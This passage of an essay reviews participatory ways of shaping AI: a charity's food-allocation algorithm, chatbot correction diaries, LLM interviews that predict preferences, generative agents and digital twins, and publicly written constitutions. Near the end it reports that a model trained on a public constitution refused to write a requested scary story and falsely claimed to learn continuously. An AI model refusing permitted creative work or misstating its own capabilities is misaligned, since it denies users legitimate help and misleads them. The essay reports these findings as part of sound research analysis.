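Lee and colleagues had not yet put the system into use when they published the work in November 2019. They had connected it to the charity's existing software and shown it to participants on a laptop. They named deployment as their next step. Their figures come from rerunning 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

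| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gini index of donations** | 68 | 42 |
| **Most donations to one organisation** | 59 | 20 |
| **Share going to the half of organisations that got least** | About 5% | About 20% |
| **Median poverty rate in the clients' area** | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| **Median distance driven** | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter drives. Since both fairness and distance improved, the dispatchers had probably not been balancing them very efficiently. Lee and colleagues think the dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent deliveries.

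It is less clear how much of the improvement came from participation. Picking eligible organisations at random gave a Gini index of 32, so donations could be spread fairly evenly without modelling anyone's values. The participants' models favoured poor areas, which random choice did not, but a designer who simply gave some weight to poverty and distance might have got similar results. The researchers did not test this. The rerun also included only two of the dispatchers' constraints: whether an organisation took that type of food and whether it was open long enough. It could not show whether a pantry would have turned a delivery down that day, or whether a volunteer would have agreed to drive there.

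### What participation added to the answers

Participants learned much of what they did after answering the comparison questions, when they saw the models the program had built from their answers. They could revise an inconsistent view, reject a model that misrepresented them, and help decide how much each group's votes should count. A survey could have asked the same questions, but it would usually have ended once people had answered them.

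The models also corrected mistaken beliefs inside the charity. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Some did, but others gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One staff member said, "I think you end up hearing from the people who care." Her colleagues discovered that some of them had been favouring medium-sized organisations and others large ones, though they all believed they were carrying out the same mission. Anyone could have put this knowledge into words, but nobody had compared the answers before the study.

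Participants generally said that the process made the algorithm fairer and that they trusted it more. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, partly because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The participants had volunteered for the study and were talking to the researchers who had built the system, so their approval is weak evidence of how other volunteers or pantries would react. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it.

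### Who takes part, and what they can change

Mona Sloane and co-authors have objected that participation in building AI can amount to unpaid work, or can merely make decisions that others have already made look participatory. Scandinavian unions were familiar with the second problem. In the 1970s the Swedish State Railways wanted a computer system to plan work at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Management put at least one union representative in each project group. The groups interviewed workers about their jobs and broke these down into steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, so that the computer could issue them as instructions.

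The workers took part, and the project collected their knowledge in great detail, but the groups never discussed whether to plan the work this way at all. Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing the design through them "more or less illusory". In 1976 the union began its own investigation, with 14 members and help from Ehn's research team. It demanded that management stop the system until the two sides had agreed on its design and use, and management accepted. Repair workers then drew up an alternative in which teams would learn every task and plan their own work. The union also asked employers to fund such investigations as part of the cost of new technology, which would answer the complaint about unpaid work.

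The Pittsburgh participants received $10 an hour, which Lee and colleagues say was partly for providing research data. A charity copying the method without a research grant might not pay its participants. In Pittsburgh, participants' votes went directly into the algorithm. Fernando Delgado and colleagues surveyed practice in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most projects, by contrast, only consult people and leave the decisions with the developers.

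Another objection is that the participants had less power than the charity and the researchers to decide what was open to change, a kind of inequality that Abeba Birhane and colleagues discuss in *Power to the People?* (2022). The participants in Pittsburgh decided how much weight to give distance relative to poverty. The charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers had chosen the final list of factors and the voting rule. When the researchers asked about other ways of combining the models, three participants had trouble thinking of any. One of them said he was "okay with it" because he did not know what else the researchers could do. His consent has some value, but he could hardly have objected to the voting rule without knowing of an alternative.

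Nobody built models of the preferences of the clients who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them because of privacy. Staff at pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Staff may well know which clients are most in need, but a client knows better than they do whether she has an oven to cook a frozen chicken. The researchers acknowledge that taking part requires time and often a phone or email account, which many clients lack, and they planned to include clients in later work.

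Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement to argue that the rules for new technologies are often set from the top down, which leaves marginalised communities with little power to deal with harms until after they occur. Young, in *Participatory AI*, thinks such tensions can be resolved if developers start from problems that affected people have identified themselves. In Pittsburgh this would have meant asking clients what was wrong before deciding to build a matching algorithm. Clients might have chosen the same problem, or cared more about opening hours than about which pantry got the next carload.

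Legal rights can give participants some power that an invitation to take part does not. From 1977, Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, including new technology, although the employer could still decide alone if the talks failed. The volunteers and pantries in Pittsburgh had no comparable right, but they could withdraw their help, which the charity depended on. The charity's clients could not put the same pressure on it.

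### Correcting a chatbot during use

Even a well-designed model will encounter situations that nobody considered while building it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that people keep shaping an AI system's behaviour while they use it. They think that values are largely tacit and depend on the situation, and that people often become aware of them only when something goes wrong.

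To find out how users might want to take part, they recruited 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who use language models in their work. Two weeks before a workshop, participants received a diary for noting any response that didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, what was wrong with the response, what they did about it and whether that helped. Like UTOPIA's methods, the diary starts from people's actual work and does not ask them to list their values in advance.

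The four workshops lasted about three hours each. Participants first discussed their diary entries, moving from what had happened to why it mattered and what value was at stake. Each group then picked one type of problem and described how it would like to work with a model instead. To help participants express things they found hard to say, the researchers had them choose pictures as metaphors and turn these into ideas for controls and displays. One participant compared using a language model to herding goats, because a few wander off for no clear reason and the herder needs to know when to step in.

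Most of the problems in the diaries were ordinary failures, such as invented sources or bad code that the chatbot had called "bulletproof". Recognizing others depended more on what the user knew. A participant who asked broadly about movements against slavery got mostly American material. Another asked how to protect distressed people in a study, and the chatbot suggested that her design was flawed unless it involved people in a mental health crisis. She might not have thought to write a rule against this beforehand, but she could explain what was wrong as soon as she read it.

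Participants usually responded by rewriting their requests, and those with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying. In the workshops they proposed alternatives, including a world map showing where an answer's material came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a way to rewind a conversation that had gone wrong. Some preferred to use the model less and suggested daily limits or a guide to when it was likely to help. One group wanted people to share what they had learned, for example in a shared library of good prompts.

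Arzberger and colleagues have not built or tested these design ideas. The researchers recruited participants through their own academic contacts, and many participants struggled to connect a bad response to a value and then to think of a control that would protect that value. A slider labelled "rigour" would help only if moving it changed the model's answers in the way the user meant. The researchers think existing methods for explaining and steering models could make such a slider work, but they did not try any in their study.

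Correcting a model during use can supply knowledge that is missing because nobody asked for it, or because the user only works out what she wants when she sees an answer. It can also keep the model up to date. However, one person's corrections don't help the next person unless the developer collects and combines them, which brings back the problems of pooling. A company with millions of users can't spend several hours with each of them, as a charity with 23 participants can.

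It also gives users more work. One participant said she was not interested in learning tricks for writing prompts. Arzberger and colleagues recognise the danger of making users responsible for repairing systems they did not build, and say taking part should be optional and developers should remain accountable for harm. Users can also correct only the mistakes they notice. The researcher who rejected the advice about mental health crises knew her field, but a student planning a first study might have followed it.

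## Interviewing people and predicting their choices

A language model can ask users what they want before it acts for them, instead of waiting for them to correct it. Some researchers have gone further and used long interviews to build software that answers new questions in a particular person's place. Researchers in both areas checked the predictions against what real people later said, and the results are the best evidence so far that AI can learn an individual's preferences.

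### Letting a language model ask

People usually tell a machine what they want by labelling examples or writing instructions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, point out that both can leave a great deal open. Someone who picks out tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve her serve, and a few examples won't show which. Someone who writes instructions has to foresee the unusual cases alone. In their alternative, a language model questions the user, then uses the conversation to predict her decisions. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

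α × (effort for the user) + β × (disagreement between the model's decisions and hers).

The weights α and β set how much each part matters. In the experiments, Li and colleagues gave each participant up to five minutes and compared how well the model then predicted the participants' decisions.

Before each question, the program gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructed it to write the question whose answer would reveal the most new information. The question had to cover a new aspect, ask for little at a time and avoid jargon. The program relied on GPT-4's general knowledge of how people differ, because it did not calculate how informative an answer would be. In one version the questions were open, such as which hobbies the person enjoyed and why. In another they had yes-or-no answers. In the third, GPT-4 invented cases for the person to judge, including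 unusual ones they might never have thought of.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: specifying which online articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like acceptable email addresses. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and some in the article task labelled existing news articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases.

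GPT-4 read what each participant had said and estimated the probability that she would answer yes to each new case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. Li and colleagues measured how far each method raised this score above what GPT-4 achieved with no information about the person. They repeated the calculation for every minute of the conversation and used the area under the resulting curve, so that methods that learned faster scored higher. If one method gains 0.1 over the first minute and stays there, while another climbs steadily to 0.1 over five minutes, both end with the same gain, but the first has nearly twice the area.

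All three kinds of questioning did better than having no information in every task, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for the invented cases. Yes-or-no questions beat participants' own descriptions in all three tasks, but the study was too small to confirm this for stealing bread. For articles, GPT-4's questions also did significantly better than labelled examples, especially when the questions were open. GPT-4's questions beat written descriptions in six of ten comparisons by final score and seven of ten by area. Participants generally rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge a case.

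In the email task, GPT-4 scored slightly lower with participants' written descriptions than with no information. The difference may be due to chance, but some participants had also stated rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This person may have forgotten to mention university addresses, or may have had no opinion about them until one appeared. Asking about an invented address ending in ".edu" would have helped in either case.

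### Finding the right question

Later work has tried to improve on GPT-4's questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a questioner that learned from its training data to begin with broad topics and move on to details. The benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) shows how much depends on asking about the right thing. Language models had to write summaries that suited a user's unstated preferences. When the user could comment freely on the drafts as well as answer the model's questions, success rates rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. The models could therefore act on a preference once they knew it, as Xu and colleagues found with household tasks. The researchers add that real users rarely stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well.

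The wording of a question can also limit what a model learns. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a language model instructed to offer fixed choices, such as a scale from 1 to 5 for how much detail the user wants. People can answer such a question quickly, but a patient can't use the scale to say that she wants every detail about side effects and nothing about how the drug works. The model is also instructed to leave a preference out of a user's profile if she says she doesn't feel strongly about it, so that nobody later mistakes an unformed preference for a settled one.

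The language model also largely determines which subjects these interviews cover. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how the tendencies of different models affect what information they collect. A model trained mostly on material about rents and floor space might interview the hospital cleaner for an hour without reaching the subject of her walk home. The simulations leave out the wording of questions and people's replies, so they cannot show how often real interviewees would steer the conversation back to what matters to them.

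### From an interview to an agent

If a model can predict a person's decisions after five minutes, it might be able to stand in for her after a longer conversation. Li and colleagues tried a version of this by having GPT-4 play users based on invented descriptions rather than real people. It imitated participants well in the article and email tasks but not in the moral one.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, started with real people instead, recruiting 1,052 American adults chosen to resemble the national population. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, using questions from the American Voices Project, a large interview study. The first question asks people to tell the story of their life, and later ones cover subjects such as race and politics. Park and colleagues used a script by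 outside researchers so that nobody could accuse them of fitting the interview to the test that followed.

The interviewing software read each scripted question aloud, then decided whether to follow up or move on. If someone said she had enjoyed nature in New Hampshire as a child, it might ask about particular trails. If someone said he was a dentist, it went on to the next question. To keep track of the conversation, it wrote short notes about the person and reread them with the latest part of the transcript. It asked roughly 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

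The researchers call the resulting stand-in a generative agent. The original version involved no training on the person's answers:

1. GPT-4o read the transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations in each role.
2. For each new question, the program chose the most relevant of the four experts and added that expert's observations to the full transcript.
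3. GPT-4o described the kind of person who would choose each possible answer, considered why this participant might choose it, and made a prediction.

One set of observations described a Republican who strongly supported his party on immigration but also supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A model given only his party would probably have been wrong about his views on abortion.

### How closely the agents matched people

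After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in several psychology experiments. Two weeks later they did all of this again, without the interview. The repeat showed how consistent each person was, and the researchers used it to calculate normalized accuracy:

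normalized accuracy = (share of a person's answers that the agent matches) / (share that she matches herself two weeks later).

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, as the study was titled in 2024, reported a normalized accuracy of 0.85 as its main result. An agent would get that score if it matched 68% of a woman's answers and she gave the same answer to 80% of the questions when asked again, because 68/80 is 0.85. The agents got fewer than 70% of the answers right, but a summary on DAIR.AI's website describes the result as "85% accuracy in replicating human responses", which sounds as if they got 85% right.

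The rate at which a person repeats her own answers is also not a true upper limit on an agent's accuracy. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, at random. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that an agent has captured 85% of what there is to know about someone.

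A 2026 revision of the study gives the raw percentages for several kinds of agent. The last two columns of this table are calculated from them.

| What the model used | Survey answers matched | Relative to the person's own match | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic facts** | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0% |
| **Other survey answers** | 69.3% | 0.87 | 47% |
| **The interview** | 69.4% | 0.87 | 47% |
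| **Interview and surveys** | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
| **Further training on other participants** | 75.2% | 0.95 | 77% |
| **The person, two weeks later** | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that knew only facts such as age and sex already reached 0.76. The interview closed about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. This substantial gain is clear evidence that a model can learn about individuals as well as types of people. The further training raised accuracy again, but it used other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test, so an office would have to ask many people a new question before it could train a model this way.

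Two hours of conversation did no better than survey answers, although combining the two helped. This counts against the idea that open conversation captures more of what people know. But the test was itself a survey, the General Social Survey, which has no question about canal paths. If an interviewee described the canal path in her own words, the agent would get no credit for knowing about it.

Interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality, but not of choices in games where participants could win money. In the 2024 results, interviews also made the agents' accuracy more even across groups. On the survey, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 12.35 percentage points with demographic agents to 7.85 with interview agents, and the gap between racial groups fell from 3.33 to 2.08. Differences between men and women were already small and hardly changed.

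### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study from Columbia University, reports a much less encouraging result. It tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate a particular person using detailed information about her. The twins were based on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

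The studies had 164 outcomes. For most of them, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

1 − (average gap between twin and person) / (range of possible answers).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

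| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| **The language model alone** | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| **14 demographic facts** | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| **More than 500 answers** | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given demographic facts, within the study's margin of error. The answers did help predict how people differed from one another, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of those differences. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all the twins' answers was only about as close to the true average as the average of ten people's answers would have been.

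The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its human's answer, by 0.175 from the bare language model's, and by 0.132 from that of an imitation based on demographics. Adding more than 500 of the person's own answers had therefore moved the twin only a short way from a stereotype.

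Accuracy was lower for people who had less education or lower incomes, or whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. This would be a serious problem for a housing office, whose applicants are likely to be poorer than average. The twins also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than people did and found targeted advertising less intrusive, so asking them whether the public would accept a decision made by twins would probably give too favourable an answer.

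### How both results can be true

The two teams gave their models different tasks, and the contrast in their results has little to do with interviews being better than questionnaires. In an earlier test, digital twins built from the Columbia dataset had an average accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Relative to that rate, the twins did as well as the interview agents.

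A model can be highly accurate without information about specific individuals. Suppose three housing applicants rate how much they value three features, from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the average rating for every applicant.

| | Quiet street | Short journey | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Cara** | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Model's prediction for each of them** | 6 | 4 | 2 |

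The model's accuracy is 0.89 by Peng and colleagues' formula. Its predictions also correlate strongly with each person's three ratings, at 1.00 for Anna and 0.87 for the other two, because they reflect that people care more about quiet streets than balconies. Park and colleagues calculated correlations this way, across one person's answers to different questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across different people's answers to the same question. The model scores zero on Peng and colleagues' measure because it predicts the same rating for everybody. If the office has one flat on a quiet street, the staff can't use the model to tell that Anna wants it most.

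A model can also rank people better without predicting their answers more accurately. Peng and colleagues give an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a twin model predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is wrong by one point, so the models are equally accurate, but only the twin model puts the two people in the right order. In the study as a whole, too, better ranking left accuracy unchanged.

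The questions also differed in how closely they related to what the models already knew. Someone who has talked for two hours about her life, politics and views on race has given many clues to her answers on a social survey. Her feelings about a new kind of surcharge are harder to infer. To find out how much of this difficulty came from the language model, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical program separately for each outcome. The program received the same profiles and up to 650 other people's answers to the question, yet its correlation stayed below 0.29. The language model saw none of those answers, but its correlation was as high as the program's when trained on about 180 people's answers. So the language model used the profiles fairly well for ranking people, but the profiles contained little information about the new questions. Much of the missing information was never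 asked for, and some may not have existed if people answered inconsistently.

A model can also look more accurate than it is when tested on familiar experiments. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment that their training text probably described, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues note that they could not check how closely the Stanford interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the transcripts are not public. The Stanford team restricts access to protect the people it interviewed.

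The 2026 revision brings the two accounts closer together. Park and colleagues report eight ways in which simulations distort a population, including too little variation and too much rationality. Combining interviews with surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people on these measures, and the model with further training closed 69.3%. Neither approach reduced the unrealistic rationality of choices in the economic games. The Columbia twins were also too rational.

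### Newer language models

Better language models have not yet solved the problem. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1, with its randomness turned off, had the best overall result, a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour, did worse than the GPT models.

One possible reason is that companies train chatbots to be helpful, and helpful answers differ from typical ones. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on research by Binz and colleagues, who compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with the assistants built from them. The assistants were worse at predicting what people do, and the gap grew over the generations from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5. The base models improved over several of those generations, so the newer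 assistants may not be worse in absolute terms. But the growing gap suggests that a developer who wants a stand-in for a person should not simply give the newest chatbot a biography.

### Whether the interview changes the answer

All these tests treat a person's later answers as the truth the model should predict. But if preferences can form while people answer questions, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the interview may help create the answers it later appears to predict.

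Li and colleagues looked for such an effect. They compared how often people said yes to each new case after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a description alone, and found no overall difference. This is reassuring about one danger, that a chatbot's questions would push everyone in the same direction. It is weaker evidence about whether asking changes preferences at all:

- Both groups had just spent time working out what they wanted, so there was no group whose preferences nobody had disturbed.
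- Opposite changes would cancel out. If the questions made ten people more tolerant of stealing bread and ten people less so, the totals would stay the same.
- Each writing group had 30 people at most. On an evenly divided case, the share who say yes would typically vary by about nine percentage points through chance alone.

The Stanford study has a similar gap. Every participant finished the interview before starting the surveys. After spending two hours telling a coherent story about their lives, participants may have given survey answers that fitted the story, which an agent with the transcript could then predict more easily. Park and colleagues' data would allow a partial test of this. If the interview's influence was only temporary, the agents should match the first answers better than those from two weeks later. To detect a lasting influence, researchers would need to give some people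 the surveys before the interview, or without one.

People can also develop preferences about how they are questioned. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes software that draws out what users want while they work. As participants gained experience with it, they began to form views about how they wanted it to question them. The researchers then followed three of them for three days, which is enough to suggest that such preferences develop but not to show how they usually do. A person's first reaction to an interviewer may therefore be a poor guide to how she would want it to question her a month later.

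An interview can help someone form a preference and still be a good interview. A good interviewer could help the hospital cleaner weigh a short walk against a room for her mother before she signs a lease. But help can be hard to tell from pressure. To check, an office could change the order of the questions or the examples for some applicants and see whether they reached the same conclusion. If they didn't, the transcripts would reflect the interviewer's influence as well as the applicants' wishes.

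### What a stand-in has not lived through

Suppose the cleaner takes a flat with a spare room, and her mother moves in. By July she has learned that she can't sleep after a late shift because her mother gets up at six. An agent built from an interview in March has no record of this, but the cleaner didn't know it in March either, so it would be unreasonable to expect the agent to report it as a fact about her.

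The agent might still have predicted the problem. Many people have written about living with a parent while working nights, and a language model is trained on far more of their accounts than the cleaner has read. It could predict better than she can what people in her position usually discover. But it lacks evidence about whether she will react as they did, and the Columbia twins' tendency to give the typical answer suggests that it would often predict that she will. Simulating the experience cannot supply that evidence, because the model would generate her reactions from the same transcript.

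*InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers on simulated interviewees and compares the transcripts with those of real people. Simulated and real interviewees expressed similar frustration when an interview went badly. But in the interviews where participants felt least comfortable, the simulations did not reproduce the causes of human discomfort. The comparison was small, using only the eight lowest-rated transcripts of each kind for each interviewer. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that models imitate common, openly expressed reactions better than personal ones.

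Simulated people may also be too articulate. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people tried a tool for practising research interviews, and nine worried that it made interviewing too easy or unrealistic. One said the simulated answers "covered everything", whereas real answers often emerge "bit by bit". A real interviewee who hesitates may be working out what she thinks, and a simulation of her that gives a complete answer at once hides that she might not have one.

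As with the kidney models, a correct prediction can leave out the reason for a choice. *What People Almost Did* (2026) distinguishes the claim that teenagers post less online from the claim that they do so because of risk rather than lack of interest. A simulation could get the first right and the second wrong. The essay recommends recording the situation, the reasoning and the action together, and checking the reasoning with the people concerned. In the housing example, an agent might correctly predict that the cleaner would refuse a flat but wrongly expect her to dislike the building, when her objection is to the canal path. The office would then offer her a nicer building on the same path.

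None of these studies followed people through a major choice. Researchers could interview tenants before a move, then ask both the tenants and the AI agents built from their interviews to predict how the tenants would feel about the flat six months later. If the agents' predictions were more accurate than the tenants' own, that would be evidence that agents can help predict preferences that have yet to form. Two-week retests can't show this, because most people's lives change little in two weeks.

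Park has argued that an agent should belong to the person it represents, as genetic data should. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, his team keeps a log where people can see what their agents are doing. Participants can withdraw their data, and agreed only to academic use. A housing office that wanted an agent to accept or refuse flats for the cleaner would need her permission, and could ask her about the flat when it phoned to get it.

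## Writing shared rules for a chatbot

An agent built from one woman's interview only has to match her, but a chatbot with millions of users also needs default rules for people it knows nothing about. Developers who pool comparisons set these defaults by merging thousands of choices into scores that nobody can read as rules. They could instead ask people to agree on written rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on legal theory, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of paid annotators. How much of people's knowledge the principles contain depends on how developers collect and combine the wording.

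### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, trains a chatbot using a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and its choices replace human comparisons in training. The developers normally write the principles, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write them.

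The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, and who had read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a platform for large online discussions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers provided 21 statements to start, and participants could add their own for others to vote on after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

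The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. One removed statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the model could not do. They then selected statements, starting with those that had the broadest support, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. After merging similar statements by hand and rewriting them as instructions for comparing answers, they had 75 principles.

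Merging kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because many people had phrased it slightly differently, but it also removed evidence of how many people had thought of it. The rewriting changed some meanings. "AI should be respectful" sets a standard that many answers can meet, while "Choose the response that is most respectful" requires as much respect as possible.

### How the score treats one group's concern

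The researchers measured support by group-aware consensus, a score meant to stop a large group from outvoting everyone else. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then estimates the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, explains how Polis makes each estimate:

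estimated agreement = (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when few people have voted. Suppose two groups of ten vote on two statements.

| | Group A | Group B | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement with uneven support** | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 11/12 × 3/12 = 0.23 |
| **Statement with even support** | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 7/12 × 7/12 = 0.34 |

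Both statements have twelve votes, but the one with even support scores higher. If group A consists of night workers who all think a rule about safe journeys is essential, their rule loses to one that both groups mildly favour, because the score doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. The Computational Democracy Project describes the calculation as dividing agreements by all votes, so a "pass" seems to lower the score as much as a "disagree". Day workers who honestly passed on a question about walking home at midnight would therefore help defeat the rule.

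A concern that mainly affects a minority can still win support if other people recognise it. The public constitution favours answers that are accessible to people with disabilities and adaptable to their needs, which no principle in Anthropic's constitution specifically addressed. Most people who voted for this principle probably had no disability, but they could see why it mattered once someone had proposed it.

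The cut-off was stricter than "a kind of rule by the majority", as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, which requires roughly 85% agreement in both groups, or at least 72% in one group if the other is unanimous. In effect, either group could block a principle. The constitution therefore has no principle on some questions that divided the groups. For example, one statement put the common good above individual preferences and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the chatbot has no guidance from the public when the two conflict.

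Only groups that Polis detects can block a principle in this way. If night workers vote like everyone else on most statements, the software will spread them across both groups. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object that a single division into groups can miss important disagreements. They also show that when groups differ in size, uneven support can score higher than even support. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. If support is 60% in each group, the score is about 0.36. If the supporters are all 30 people in the small group and 30 in the large one, the score is about 0.43, so the smaller group has some extra influence.

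Blair and colleagues propose using each statement to divide people by whether they approve of it, then averaging over all these divisions. In one version, a statement scores higher the more its supporters disagree about other statements. This would recognise many more kinds of disagreement, and in their tests it was less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's score. It still uses only approval and disapproval, so a rule that someone urgently needs counts the same as one they mildly like.

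### How the public's chatbot behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. According to the paper's text, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly higher on harmlessness, by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability.

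None of these tests measured whether the public model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle. The published examples give some indication. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model did not take a view, while the public model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the public's emphasis on facts and objectivity.

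In other examples, the principles worked badly. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the researchers connect this with a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly said that it could not. The researchers link the public model's answer to a principle about learning from mistakes.

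People who want a chatbot not to be scary are probably not thinking of users who ask for ghost stories. They might add an exception if someone showed them that case. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behavior and letting them discuss the statements as well as vote on them.

### Linking values to situations

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that voting on statements favours vague ones. They cite the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is easy to accept but gives a chatbot almost no guidance. They are less fair when they include "The AI should not give advice" among the values the public process found, since Huang and colleagues list it among the statements that failed.

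Their alternative is the moral graph, a map of values and the situations in which people consider one value wiser than another. They recruited 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering.

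If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about a choice from the participant's own life and what they had paid attention to when making it. It tried to separate what people care about for its own sake from practical requirements. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one that allows an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. GPT-4 wrote each value on a "values card" as a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. On the abortion question, one card might be about finding ways to support the girl's own choice, and another about finding people with more life experience who could help her.

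To learn how the values fitted together, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. A wiser value was supposed to clarify what had really mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else important. If most participants judged that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

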